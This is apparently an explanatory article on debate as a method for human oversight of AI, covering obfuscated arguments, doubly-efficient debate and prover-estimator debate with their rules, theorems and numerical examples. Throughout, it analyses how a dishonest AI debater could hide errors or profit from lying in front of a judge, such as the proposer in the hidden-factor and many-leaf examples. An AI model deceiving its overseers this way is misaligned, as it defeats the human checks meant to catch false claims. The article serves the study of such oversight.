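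The judge could instead reject the argument unless the proposer proves every step. But then a dishonest critic can defeat a correct argument by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere. The proposer can successfully defend any step the critic selects, but the critic can then say the mistake is in another. To answer this, the proposer would have to go through the whole tree, which is the work debate was meant to avoid.

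Even if the judge saw every step, small doubts would add up. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for honest arguments about their physics puzzles, and one tree had around 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. If 30 claims must all be true, and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect people who don't know the subject to be even 99% sure of each claim.

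A compromise between the two rules doesn't help much either, because correct and obfuscated arguments look nearly the same to the judge. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that the critic doubts, and checks one step. That step is always right in a correct argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one, so the judge ends up accepting both with nearly the same probability.

The judge needs some other way to tell whether the critic's failure to find an error means anything. The honest side might argue that its own argument is clear enough for an opponent to find any flaw in it, or that the other side's argument seems designed to prevent this. A reader of *Debate update* suggested holding a second debate on that question. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but a debater's reasons may be hard to justify to a judge. For example, a physicist may feel from long experience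 that one approach to a problem is clean and another will get messy, but be unable to support this feeling with an argument.

An AI model may have the same trouble with what it has learned from its training data. In principle, it could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that the rule worked well on each half of the data, and let the critic choose which half to dispute. But as Barnes told Filan, a reasonably efficient model would not have kept a record of how the rule performed on every example. Neither side would know which half to examine. An honest debater can therefore be right, and have good grounds for its confidence, but lack an argument that a layperson could check.

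Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only when random checking would probably find a flaw if there were one. Random checking can do this when the argument is short enough, or when its conclusion can be false only if many steps are false. Li and colleagues later built their weighted sampling on the second condition. Prover-estimator debate instead lets the critic express its doubt as probabilities, so it doesn't have to name the false step.

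If the argument is short, the debaters may not need to narrow the dispute. They can write out every step and have a model trained to imitate human judges check them all. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can then settle only problems in MA, the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time using random numbers. The researchers had hoped for PSPACE, where the full argument may be exponentially long.

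## What changes if the proposer must write out the whole argument?

With halving, the proposer states only ten of the 1,024 balances. If it had to hand over all of them at the start, the critic could add up the payments itself, compare its balances with the proposer's, and mark the first one that differs. The judge would then redo one addition.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a family of protocols on this idea and called it **doubly-efficient debate** because it limits computation for both the judge and the honest debater. The 2018 theory limited only the judge. Doubly-efficient debate works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, but in return the critic can always find a mistake if there is one.

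### Why the critic can now find the error

The proposer writes a transcript that records every step of its work, with each step small enough for a person to check. The critic challenges one step as wrong and lists the earlier entries that the step depends on. The judge reads only those entries and asks a human at most one question. If the step is right, the proposer wins.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the entries before it. In the earlier example, every balance from payment 700 on is £50 too high, but only one addition is wrong. A critic that marked balance 900 would lose, because that balance follows correctly from balance 899. The critic has to mark the first wrong balance, which it can find by going through the same steps as the proposer. That takes about as much computation as writing an honest transcript.

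An obfuscated argument depends on claims that nobody can check in a reasonable time, and a full transcript can't include such claims as steps. In the debate about RSA-2048, a person can't check "no factor in this interval" directly, so the proposer would have to write out every division, and there are far too many. A proposer arguing that the number is composite can easily write out the Miller–Rabin test, which takes a few thousand multiplications.

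When a step calls for human judgement instead of arithmetic, the critic predicts what a person would say. In a follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York state laws. A few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, which the legislators who passed the laws didn't realise. An opponent who knew the law as well as Moses could have read each bill clause by clause and shown the legislators which clause gave him that power.

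### Guarantees when human answers are fixed

The simplest theorems assume that a human always gives the same answer to the same question, in which case the honest side wins every debate. The table lists the main results, including those for answers that vary, which the next part explains. *T* is the number of steps in the computation, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question to a human. The entries omit constant factors.

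| Protocol | Problems it covers | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed answers | Any computation with *T* steps and memory *S* | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Full transcript, fixed answers | Any computation with *T* steps | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Full transcript of a check on the proposer's own solution, fixed answers | NP with a human-judgement oracle | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
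| Full transcript, variable answers | Computations with *T* steps and sensitivity *K* | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |
| Full transcript of a check on the proposer's own solution, variable answers | MA with a human-judgement oracle, if the check has sensitivity *K* | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

"Constant" means that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With fixed answers, one judgement is enough for a transcript of a thousand steps or a million. The factor log *T* comes from keeping track of positions. For example, specifying one entry among a million takes 20 bits.

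The table includes halving because the 2023 paper also analyses it with limited debaters. The honest debater takes as long as it would with a full transcript, because it has to run the whole computation to know the midpoints. When the debaters have no shortcut, halving therefore reduces how much they write but not how much they compute. The judge must also read the complete memory state at every midpoint, which is why *S* appears in the judge's time. With a full transcript, the judge can skip almost all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination to include this selective reading and the right to question separate copies of a debater.

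In the first two rows, both debaters receive the instructions in advance. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, so she writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies. The model's instructions are to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run specified statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, so that instruction calls the oracle.

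The third row covers a researcher who only asks the question. The proposer then has to write the plan, justify each part of it, and carry it out. Complexity theorists call such a self-supplied solution a witness. The debate is about whether the witness passes a check that people could do themselves if they had enough time. The theorem counts the honest debater's time only from the point when it has the witness, so it puts no limit on the work of finding a good plan. (It states this time as proportional to *T*, but its proof takes over the *T* log *T* bound from the row above.)

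### When people disagree

Fixed answers are unrealistic for a question such as whether a study has a clear flaw. In the version of the paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest modelling human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, the oracle returns "flawed" with probability ¾.

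This brings back the difficulty with chance that Irving and colleagues had left open in 2018, since a dishonest proposer could write down whichever result suits it. The 2023 protocol takes this choice away by building the transcript in *T* rounds, one for each step:

1. The proposer states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
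3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the entry is "yes", and otherwise it is "no".
4. The critic may stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong.

Suppose the proposer states a probability of 0.75 for "this study is flawed" and the debaters' random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the transcript records the study as flawed and the meta-analysis leaves it out. If either debater picks its number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random, whatever the other debater does. The debaters get the numbers by questioning separate copies of each other, so neither can adjust its number to the other's.

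If the critic stops the debate, the judge asks many human raters the disputed question and compares the share who say "yes" with the proposer's figure. The proposer wins if the two are close enough. If the critic never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides the outcome without any human judgements.

The proposer therefore has to defend only its estimate of how many people would say the study is flawed, not the claim that it is flawed. An honest proposer and an honest critic each make this estimate independently by simulating many human answers, and the critic stops the debate only if the two estimates differ by more than sampling error could explain.

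### Small errors that add up

Neither side can estimate a probability perfectly, and a long computation may turn many tiny errors into a large one. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the final answer is. Let *M* be the computation, *x* the problem it receives, *O* the true human-judgement oracle, and *O*′ any other oracle. The computation is ***K*-Lipschitz** if, for every *x*,

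|P(*M* says yes to *x* using *O*) − P(*M* says yes to *x* using *O*′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between *O* and *O*′ on any one question).

If *K* = 2, errors of up to one percentage point in the human probabilities change the probability of the final "yes" by less than two points. A computation of *T* steps never needs a *K* much larger than *T*, but the protocol is only useful if *K* is much smaller than *T*.

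The conference version compares two statistics about a yes-or-no survey: the share of people who say yes, and whether the number who say yes is odd. Suppose all 1,000 people would certainly say no, but each person's probability of saying yes is estimated at 0.1%. The expected share of yes answers rises by only 0.1 percentage points, while the probability of an odd number rises from zero to 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a statistic this fragile is hardly worth computing, because one mistaken answer can reverse it.

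But some fragile rules are natural. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, and the rule is to ask one random rater about each and accept the contract only if all of them approve. The contract always passes if every possible rater would approve every passage, but it passes only 37% of the time if one rater in a thousand would object to each passage. *K* must then be above 600, so *K*² is above 360,000, while reading the whole contract would take only 1,000 judgements. In general, the protocol saves human work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

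A better rule can often fix this. Chen and colleagues, who need a similar condition for protocols with a single model, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If 15 raters vote on each passage, it makes almost no difference to the contract whether 98% or 99% of people would approve a passage. The transcript becomes about 15 times longer, but the debaters only predict the extra votes. Voting doesn't help when opinion on a passage is almost evenly split.

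Even a small *K* can require many raters. The 2023 protocol sets *d* = 150*K* and has the judge collect 192 *d*² ln 100 answers to the disputed question. For *K* = 1, this is about 20 million answers, and the proposer loses if its figure is off by 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points) or more. The number of answers is "constant" only in that it stays the same for longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these values to make the proof work, and a more careful analysis could probably lower them. They also checked the theorem with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, using somewhat different constants and an outside source of random numbers.

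With variable answers, the honest side no longer wins every time. If the computation is itself right with probability above ⅔, the theorem guarantees that the judge accepts a correct claim at least 60% of the time (a completeness of at least ⅗) and a false one at most 40% of the time (a soundness error of at most ⅖). Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of either mistake to below about one in twenty.

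### A dishonest side with unlimited computation

These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. With fixed answers, this is because more computation can help a liar choose its false step but can't make that step correct, and the honest critic will reach it by going through the transcript. The critic needs enough computation to check *T* steps, regardless of how much the proposer has.

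When answers vary, a dishonest critic can also watch the random results and stop the debate when they are going against it. The judge then tests the proposer's latest probability. If this is accurate, the proposer passes with a probability above 49/50, so a critic that is about to lose gains very little by stopping. Subtracting this small gain and the allowances for estimation errors from the original ⅔ still leaves more than ⅗. A dishonest proposer can't steer the random results, because the honest critic's number is independent of the proposer's.

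In this sense, the protocol makes lying harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues had to assume. The proof covers only differences in computation, though. It assumes that the honest debater can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether approximate predictions would be enough. Systematic mistakes by the human judges also remain a problem, which they listed as future work in their conference slides.

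The theorem shows that a model has enough compute to follow some honest strategy that wins more often than not. It does not show that training will produce an honest debater, because training rewards a model for finding such a strategy but may fail to find it.

### The length of the full check

Requiring the whole argument removes the main attraction of recursive debate, which is that the proposer doesn't have to write most of the tree. For a billion payments, the proposer must write a billion balances instead of thirty. A proposer that did the sum already has those balances, but the requirement is much harder to meet for a model that reached its answer by a shortcut.

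*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data and can apply it in a moment. But an argument that a person could check step by step might be as long as the training data. The theorem still holds for this argument, and the honest debater still needs only slightly more time than *T*, but *T* is so large that no model could produce the argument.

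Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that all of a model's reasoning should, in principle, be divisible into steps a human can check. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that a simple idealised computer can imitate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so one should be able to imitate the other with a polynomial slowdown. They add that this helps little in practice. If the number of steps grew as the hundredth power of the reasoning's length, ten steps for the model could become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a person.

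The reply also leaves open what the long version would establish. A person could in principle check every multiplication inside a neural network, but this would only show that the network ran correctly, not that its answer was right. The 2023 paper requires reasoning in ordinary language that careful people could confirm given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this requirement as a key limitation of their results.

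The post therefore tries to bring back zooming in by adding a second oracle, which stands for the model's own intuition and can answer questions that people can't. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which is an intuitive judgement that would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full transcript would have a million steps. In a two-level debate, the proposer writes out the first 1,000 steps, the critic picks one, and the proposer writes out the 1,000 steps behind it, for a total of 2,000. With three levels, the proposer would write 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

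This works if the models know the answer to every intermediate question. But the second oracle can also return "I don't know", and a dishonest proposer can write "yes" or "no" instead. If one of the 1,000 answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic has to examine all of them at 1,000 steps each, so the debate again takes a million steps. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore returns as soon as the proposer may leave part of its argument unwritten.

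Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the critic test whether the proposer can solve problems of the kind it claims to have solved. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two large primes of its own choice and gives the product to a fresh copy of the proposer. If the copy again claims that no interval contains a factor, the critic can disprove the claim by revealing one of the primes. This works only if the critic can make problems that have a hidden solution and look just like the real ones. That is easy for factoring, but for some other problems, such as finding an input that a cryptographic hash function turns into a string of zeros, hiding a solution is as hard as finding one.

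Even in the factoring example, the copy could answer that it doesn't know. This would count against the proposer only if the test problem and the original were equally hard for it. Brown-Cohen and Irving had no satisfactory way to express that condition mathematically.

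## How does prover-estimator debate stop a proposer from hiding an error?

Prover-estimator debate is designed for a critic that knows an argument is wrong but can't find the error. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, not name a faulty step. The proposer then has to pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

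Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in June 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published corrected rules and proofs in July 2026. They explain the idea with code review. Finding a bug is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. If the code fails and neither side can locate the bug, the reviewer gives low probabilities to the claims that its parts work, and the programmer can't reliably single out any of these probabilities as unreasonable. Not knowing where the error is therefore protects the estimator, rather than the proposer as in older debates.

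### The rules and the rewards

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the depth *d* and a number ρ (rho), which limits how much errors grow from one level to the next. If the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *e*, its probability for the claim above is off by at most ρ × *e*. If the aggregator requires all of four subclaims to be true, ρ is 4, because four 5% chances of error can add up to a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

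The debate then runs as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches the proposer's answer, the proposer earns a small initial reward.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
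3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the aggregator turns it into an answer to the claim. The proposer gains or loses according to how this answer compares with the probability it criticised.
4. The proposer picks one subclaim. The estimator's figures already imply a probability that this subclaim is true, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
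5. After *d* splits, the proposer once more says whether the probability is too low or too high, and the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

Neither debater controls the random draws. The rewards are:

| Stage | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| Initial answer | *r*ᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches the proposer's answer, otherwise 0 |
| Round *k*, counting down from *d* to 1 | *r*ᵏ × *s* × (*m* − *p*) |
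| Judge's decision | *s* × (*v* − *p*) |

Here *r* = 1/ρ, and *p* is the probability criticised by the proposer. The sign *s* is +1 if the proposer called *p* too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The aggregator's answer *m* and the judge's verdict *v* are each 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains.

Suppose the estimator gives the last subclaim a probability of 0.7 and the proposer calls this too low. The proposer gains 0.3 if the judge finds the subclaim true and loses 0.7 if the judge finds it false. If such subclaims are true 70% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out. The proposer gains on average only if the estimator's probability is wrong in the direction the proposer claimed.

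The rounds before the judge's decision apply the same scoring to the estimator's consistency, so the proposer can gain if the estimator gives a conclusion a low probability but gives everything that supports it a high one. For example, if the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and its probabilities for the subclaims then imply 0.6, a proposer that called 0.2 too low gains *r*ᵏ × 0.4 on average.

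The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, up to 1 for the judge's decision. This lets an honest proposer win back later whatever a dishonest estimator took from it earlier. The initial reward is the smallest, but it is the one that pays for right answers. Without it, an honest proposer facing an honest estimator would earn nothing, because every other term would be zero. (The formula for the total payoff in the 2026 paper leaves the initial reward out, but the proof of soundness includes it.)

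Another rule stops the proposer from changing its argument to suit the route the debate took. At the bottom of the tree, a fresh copy of the proposer, which hasn't seen the debate, supplies the part of the full argument that the last subclaim refers to, and the judge rules on that part.

### Four intervals and one hidden factor

Suppose the debate about whether a large number is prime had only one level, with four intervals, and the judge could somehow check a whole interval. Then *d* = 1, *q* = 4, ρ = 4 and *r* = 1/4. In this example, the number is composite, exactly one interval contains a factor, and neither debater can tell which.

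The proposer answers "prime". The estimator has run the Miller–Rabin test, so it gives this answer a probability of 0. The draw comes out "not prime", so the proposer gets no initial reward. The proposer then claims that 0 is too low and presents its four subclaims.

Because one subclaim is false, the estimator gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations with exactly one false subclaim, and 0 to every other combination. Under these probabilities, each interval has a 3/4 chance of being free of factors, but there is no chance that all four are. Whichever combination is drawn, the aggregator returns "not prime". This matches the estimator's original 0, so the proposer's reward for the round is 1/4 × (0 − 0) = 0.

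The proposer now picks an interval. If it calls 3/4 too low, it gains 1/4 in three cases out of four and loses 3/4 in the fourth. If it calls 3/4 too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Its expected payoff is 0 either way, and so is its expected payoff from the whole debate.

An honest proposer whose number is prime does better. The estimator gives "prime" a probability of 1, the draw matches, and the proposer earns (1/4)² = 1/16. The estimator also gives each interval a probability of 1, so neither player gains or loses anything more. The proposer in the first debate could also have earned 1/16 by answering "composite".

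The estimator is penalized if it uses the same figures against a true claim. Suppose the number is prime and the estimator still gives 0 for the claim and 3/4 for each interval. Whichever interval the honest proposer picks, it calls 3/4 too low and gains 1/4, which is more than the 1/16 it missed at the start.

These are averages, and the result of a single debate can be quite different. A lying proposer that always calls 3/4 too low gains 1/4 in three debates out of four, which is four times what an honest proposer gains, and loses all of it in the fourth. In a tree with five levels of four intervals, the estimator would give each leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024. The liar would then gain about 0.001 in nearly every debate and lose almost 1 in one debate out of 1,024, while an honest proposer would gain 1/4,096, or about 0.0002, every time. A model in training might go through hundreds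 of debates before its results showed any disadvantage to lying.

The average advantage of honesty in this tree, 1/4,096, is also no larger than it would be against a critic that guesses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 1/*q*ᵈ against a guessing critic and about 1/ρᵈ in their protocol, and ρ equals *q* when all subclaims must be true. The training signal therefore improves only for arguments whose ρ is well below their width, *q*.

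The example also assumes that neither side knows where the factor is. Suppose the proposer made the number by multiplying two primes and knows that the smaller one lies in the third interval. It could pick that interval, call 3/4 too high, and gain 3/4 every time. The theory prevents this by letting the estimator consult the proposer's strategy. Before giving its probabilities, the estimator can work out which interval the proposer would pick and which way it would bet. The proposer must act on its hidden knowledge to profit from it, so its strategy reveals that knowledge. The estimator then puts all its doubt on the third interval, which brings the proposer's gain back to 0.

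This is one reason Irving wants the two models to be similar. In the discussion of the 2025 announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving, he also suggests letting the estimator see the proposer's thoughts or context.

### Why the estimates have to fit together

Suppose the estimator only gave each interval a 3/4 probability of being free of factors. If the protocol drew the four answers independently, all four intervals would come out free of factors with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. But the estimator has said that the number has no chance of being prime. A proposer that claimed this probability of 0 was too low would gain 1/4 × 0.32, or about 0.079, on average, while an honest proposer would gain only 1/16, or 0.0625. The proposer would therefore gain more by lying, even though nobody had learned anything about where the factor is.

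If the estimator treats the intervals as independent, both of its options reward the lying proposer. It could remove the inconsistency by raising its probability for "prime" to 32%, but this gives the proposer about 0.02 from the initial reward. Or it could lower its probability for each interval to 1/2, so that the probability of all four being free of factors is only 6%. But each interval is free of factors three times out of four, so the proposer would call 1/2 too low and gain an average of 1/4 from the judge's decision.

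The estimator gives probabilities for whole combinations of answers because it can't use four separate probabilities to express that exactly one subclaim is false. Under the 2025 rules, it gave its estimates one after another, each depending on the answers drawn so far: 3/4 for the first interval, 2/3 for the second if the first was free of factors, then 1/2, then 0. These estimates describe the same combinations, but the 2025 rules also carried the conditional probability into the next round. The fourth interval would have reached the judge with a probability of 0 or 1, depending on the draw, and a proposer could have profited by betting against either. The 2026 rules instead carry forward the overall probability of the chosen subclaim, which is 3/4 for every interval.

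### Probabilities that pass for the truth

The estimator's task was easy with the four intervals because both sides knew equally little about all of them. In a real argument, the proposer may know some subclaims for certain, have a hunch about others and know nothing about the rest. The proof has to show that suitable probabilities exist even then, and that the estimator can produce them with a reasonable amount of computation.

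Prover-estimator debate relies on outcome indistinguishability, a concept that Dwork, Kim and colleagues developed in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) to explain what a probability means for an event that happens only once. Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, so no outcome can confirm the 70%. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the program using patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either what really happened or random draws that follow the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot distinguish the real outcomes from the drawn ones with any of its available tests.

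A program can pass even if its estimates are wrong for every patient. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival would pass, because the board cannot show that it is wrong.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator is the program and the proposer is the board. The "file" is the question together with the proposer's subclaims, and the "outcome" is the list of answers to those subclaims. Let *x* be the file, *h*(*x*) the estimator's probabilities, *z* a list of answers drawn from them, and *z*\* the list of true answers. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to a small error δ, if every test *f* in a given class satisfies

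|average of *f*(*x*, *z*\*, *h*(*x*)) − average of *f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))| < δ.

The tests may look at the estimator's probabilities, because the proposer sees them before it chooses a subclaim.

This condition limits what the proposer can earn because the proposer's choices amount to a test. The proposer picks a subclaim and a sign *s*, and the test reports *s* times the answer to that subclaim. The test averages *s* × *v* with true answers and *s* × *p* with drawn answers, and the difference is exactly the proposer's expected reward from the judge's decision. If the proposer could earn δ or more from that decision, its choices would be a test that distinguishes the estimator's answers from the true ones, which the condition rules out.

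In the earlier rounds, replacing the drawn answers to the subclaims with the true ones changes the expected reward by less than δ. The aggregator then returns the true answer to the claim. Comparing this answer with the estimator's earlier probability is the same kind of test one level higher, and it adds less than another δ to the change. For the initial reward, the drawn answer can match the proposer's answer only about as often as the true answer does.

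All of these are averages over many questions. For any one composite number, the factor lies in a particular interval, and a proposer that happened to pick that interval could win. The condition only rules out a method of picking that works across the whole range of questions.

The tests also can't use the estimator's responses to other arguments. Dwork and colleagues show that under this restriction, when the board sees only the predictions for the patients in its files, a program of moderate size can always pass. Its size grows in proportion to the size of the tests divided by the square of the permitted error. If the board may also question the program about any patients, the permitted error appears in the exponent of the size, and they prove under plausible assumptions that the computation required can't be polynomial.

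### What the theorem says about a lying proposer

Theorem 6.1 of the 2026 paper turns this into a guarantee of soundness. Fix any strategy for the proposer, any distribution of questions, and any positive number η (eta). There is then an estimator for which

proposer's average payoff ≤ (share of questions it answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

With *d* = 1 and ρ = 4, a proposer that is right about 90% of questions earns at most 0.9/16 + η, or 0.05625 + η. A proposer that is always right and can support its answers with suitable arguments earns at least 0.0625. So a proposer that is wrong about a tenth of the questions earns at least 0.00625 − η less.

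The theorem doesn't require the proposer's argument to have the agreed ρ, or either debater to be able to solve the subclaims. A dishonest proposer therefore gains nothing by making its argument more fragile or its subclaims harder to solve. These two conditions only affect whether an honest proposer can earn its reward.

The number η is the total allowance for small errors in the estimator's probabilities. The proof allows up to 2δ for each round and a little more for the initial reward, for a total of (2*d* + 1)δ. The estimator therefore has to keep δ at or below η/(2*d* + 1).

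It also matters that the proposer's strategy comes first and the estimator is made to suit it. Li and colleagues point out that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the proposer's in a complicated way. An estimator that keeps one proposer's profit near zero may leave a different proposer plenty to exploit.

### A list of corrections that nobody can write down

To prove that a suitable estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to build one using online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a set of numbers in small steps. The method guarantees a bound on the average error, even if an opponent chooses each new challenge after seeing the current numbers.

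The estimator starts with no information, so it gives every combination of answers the same probability. With four intervals there are 16 combinations, and each interval is free of factors with probability 1/2. The true value is 3/4, so a proposer that bets that 1/2 is too low gains 1/4 on average. This bet distinguishes the estimator's answers from the truth, and the procedure uses it to correct them. It adds a little to the probability of every combination in which the chosen interval is free of factors, then moves to the nearest set of valid probabilities.

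Another test might check whether all four intervals are free of factors. This never happens for a composite number, but the estimator still gives it some probability, so the next correction reduces that probability. The procedure continues until no test in the class has an advantage of δ or more.

The guarantee for online gradient descent limits how many corrections this can take. After *T* corrections, the average advantage of the tests used so far is at most 3 × √(2^*q*) / √*T*. Each test had an advantage of at least δ, so the procedure must stop within 9 × 2^*q* / δ² corrections. In the example with four intervals, if we want η to be a tenth of the honest reward, or 1/160, then δ is 1/480 and the limit is about 33 million corrections.

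The finished estimator is the list of these corrections. Given a new question, it starts from equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order. Applying a correction requires working out what the proposer would do, but not which subclaims are true, so the estimator can assign good probabilities to subclaims it cannot solve.

To find each correction on the list, the procedure has to compare the estimator's answers with the true ones, and the true answers may take exponential computation to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run the procedure. They use it only to show that the list would be short, which doesn't require knowing what is on it.

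The theorem establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find one. The procedure in the proof uses the true answers to all the subclaims, while training uses only the judge's verdicts on a few leaves and the consistency rewards. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, raised the possibility that proving only that small estimators exist is too weak a result to matter in practice. The evidence so far is limited, but Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in both roles and did not get the behaviour that the theory predicts.

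### How large the estimator may have to be

The theorem bounds the size of the estimator, up to a constant factor, by

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η².

Size here means the number of elementary operations, one of which can be a call to the proposer, and *n* is the length of the question in bits. Each part of the formula comes from a step in the proof:

- *d*²/η² is what 1/δ² becomes when δ = η/(2*d* + 1).
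- *q* × *n* is the cost of one test, which has to read all the subclaims and run the aggregator on their answers.
- 2^(3*q*) is the product of three factors of 2^*q*. The number of corrections grows with 2^*q*, each correction changes the probabilities of all 2^*q* combinations, and the proof charges for 2^*q* once more because the estimator has to write out the whole distribution.

This applies to one round. A whole debate has about *d* of them, which makes the total proportional to *d*³.

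The factor 2^(3*q*) is manageable only when a claim is split into few subclaims. It is 4,096 with four subclaims, about a billion with ten, and about 10¹⁸ with twenty. For a vote among 99 published papers, as in Li and colleagues' social-science example, it would be about 10⁸⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a small constant.

They could have used a later method by Dwork and colleagues, which scales only linearly with the number of combinations but adds a factor that depends on the number of different tests. When the tests come from a neural network, this factor is about the number of weights in the network, which can be many billions. When *q* is small, accepting the extra powers of 2^*q* is more efficient.

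The other difficulty is η. An always-honest proposer may earn no more than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If η were that large, the theorem would allow a proposer that is always wrong to earn just as much. So η has to be a small fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. In their result about training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ε (epsilon) is roughly the share of wrong answers they are willing to tolerate. The bound on the estimator's size then becomes

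*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² × ρ²ᵈ⁺² / ε².

The size now grows exponentially with the depth of the debate, at a rate that depends on ρ. If all subclaims must be true, then ρ = *q*, and ρ²ᵈ⁺² is larger than the square of the number of leaves. For the tree with 1,024 leaves, ρ²ᵈ⁺² is about 17 million, not counting the other factors. A critic with that much computation could go through a full transcript instead, as in doubly-efficient debate.

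The comparison is more favorable if each claim depends on a majority of its subclaims. Suppose a claim holds when more than half of 16 subclaims are true, and all 16 are. Eight would have to be false to overturn it, so ρ is 16/8 = 2. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by 16 but the estimator's size by only about 4, so the size grows roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. In general, the estimator grows more slowly than the tree if ρ is below the square root of *q*.

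But with 16 subclaims, the fixed factor 2^(3*q*) is about 280 trillion. If we tolerate 10% wrong answers, take the unknown constant as 1 and ignore *n*, the bound first drops below the number of leaves at a depth of 36, where the tree has about 10⁴³ leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the estimator needs computation comparable to the proposer's. They mean this in the complexity-theory sense that the estimator's size is polynomial in *n* when *q* and ρ are fixed and the depth grows with the logarithm of *n*.

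The bound covers the worst case, and a particular argument may need a much smaller estimator. In the example with four intervals, the estimator only had to run one primality test and divide by four. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether any argument requires an estimator anywhere near as large as the proof allows.

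## Which correct arguments does prover-estimator debate reject?

An estimator can defeat a correct argument by spreading a little doubt over many subclaims. Suppose the proposer claims that a majority of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and exactly 50 of them do. The estimator gives this true claim a probability of 0. It justifies this by claiming that exactly one of the 50 papers does not support the assumption, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each paper then has a 98% chance of supporting it. The judge can check only individual papers, so the proposer has to pick one and argue that 98% is too low. If the judge confirms that the paper supports the assumption, the proposer gains only 0.02, even though the estimator's probability for the majority claim was off by 1.

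If 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the estimator loses much more by using the same trick. Removing the majority would take 17 wrong papers, so the estimator has to claim that a random 17 of the 66 are wrong. This gives each supporting paper a 74% chance of being right, and the proposer gains 0.26 when the judge confirms one.

Both arguments are correct, but prover-estimator debate rewards the second and gives the first almost no reward. The number ρ measures the difference between the arguments.

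### Stability

Let *f*(*z*) be the aggregator's answer to a claim when the subclaims have the answers *z*, and let *z*\* be the correct answers. The estimator gives a probability distribution over all possible *z*, which implies an overall probability *p*ᵢ that subclaim *i* is true. The step from subclaims to claim is **ρ-stable** if every distribution the estimator could give satisfies

|P(*f*(*z*) = 1) − *f*(*z*\*)| ≤ ρ × (the largest |*p*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ\*| over all subclaims *i*).

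The left side is the estimator's error about the conclusion, and the bracket on the right is its largest error about any one subclaim. With 50 papers out of 99, the estimator can be off by 1 about the conclusion while being off by no more than 0.02 about any subclaim, so ρ has to be at least 50. An argument is stable enough for the debate if every split in it satisfies the condition with the ρ agreed on at the start.

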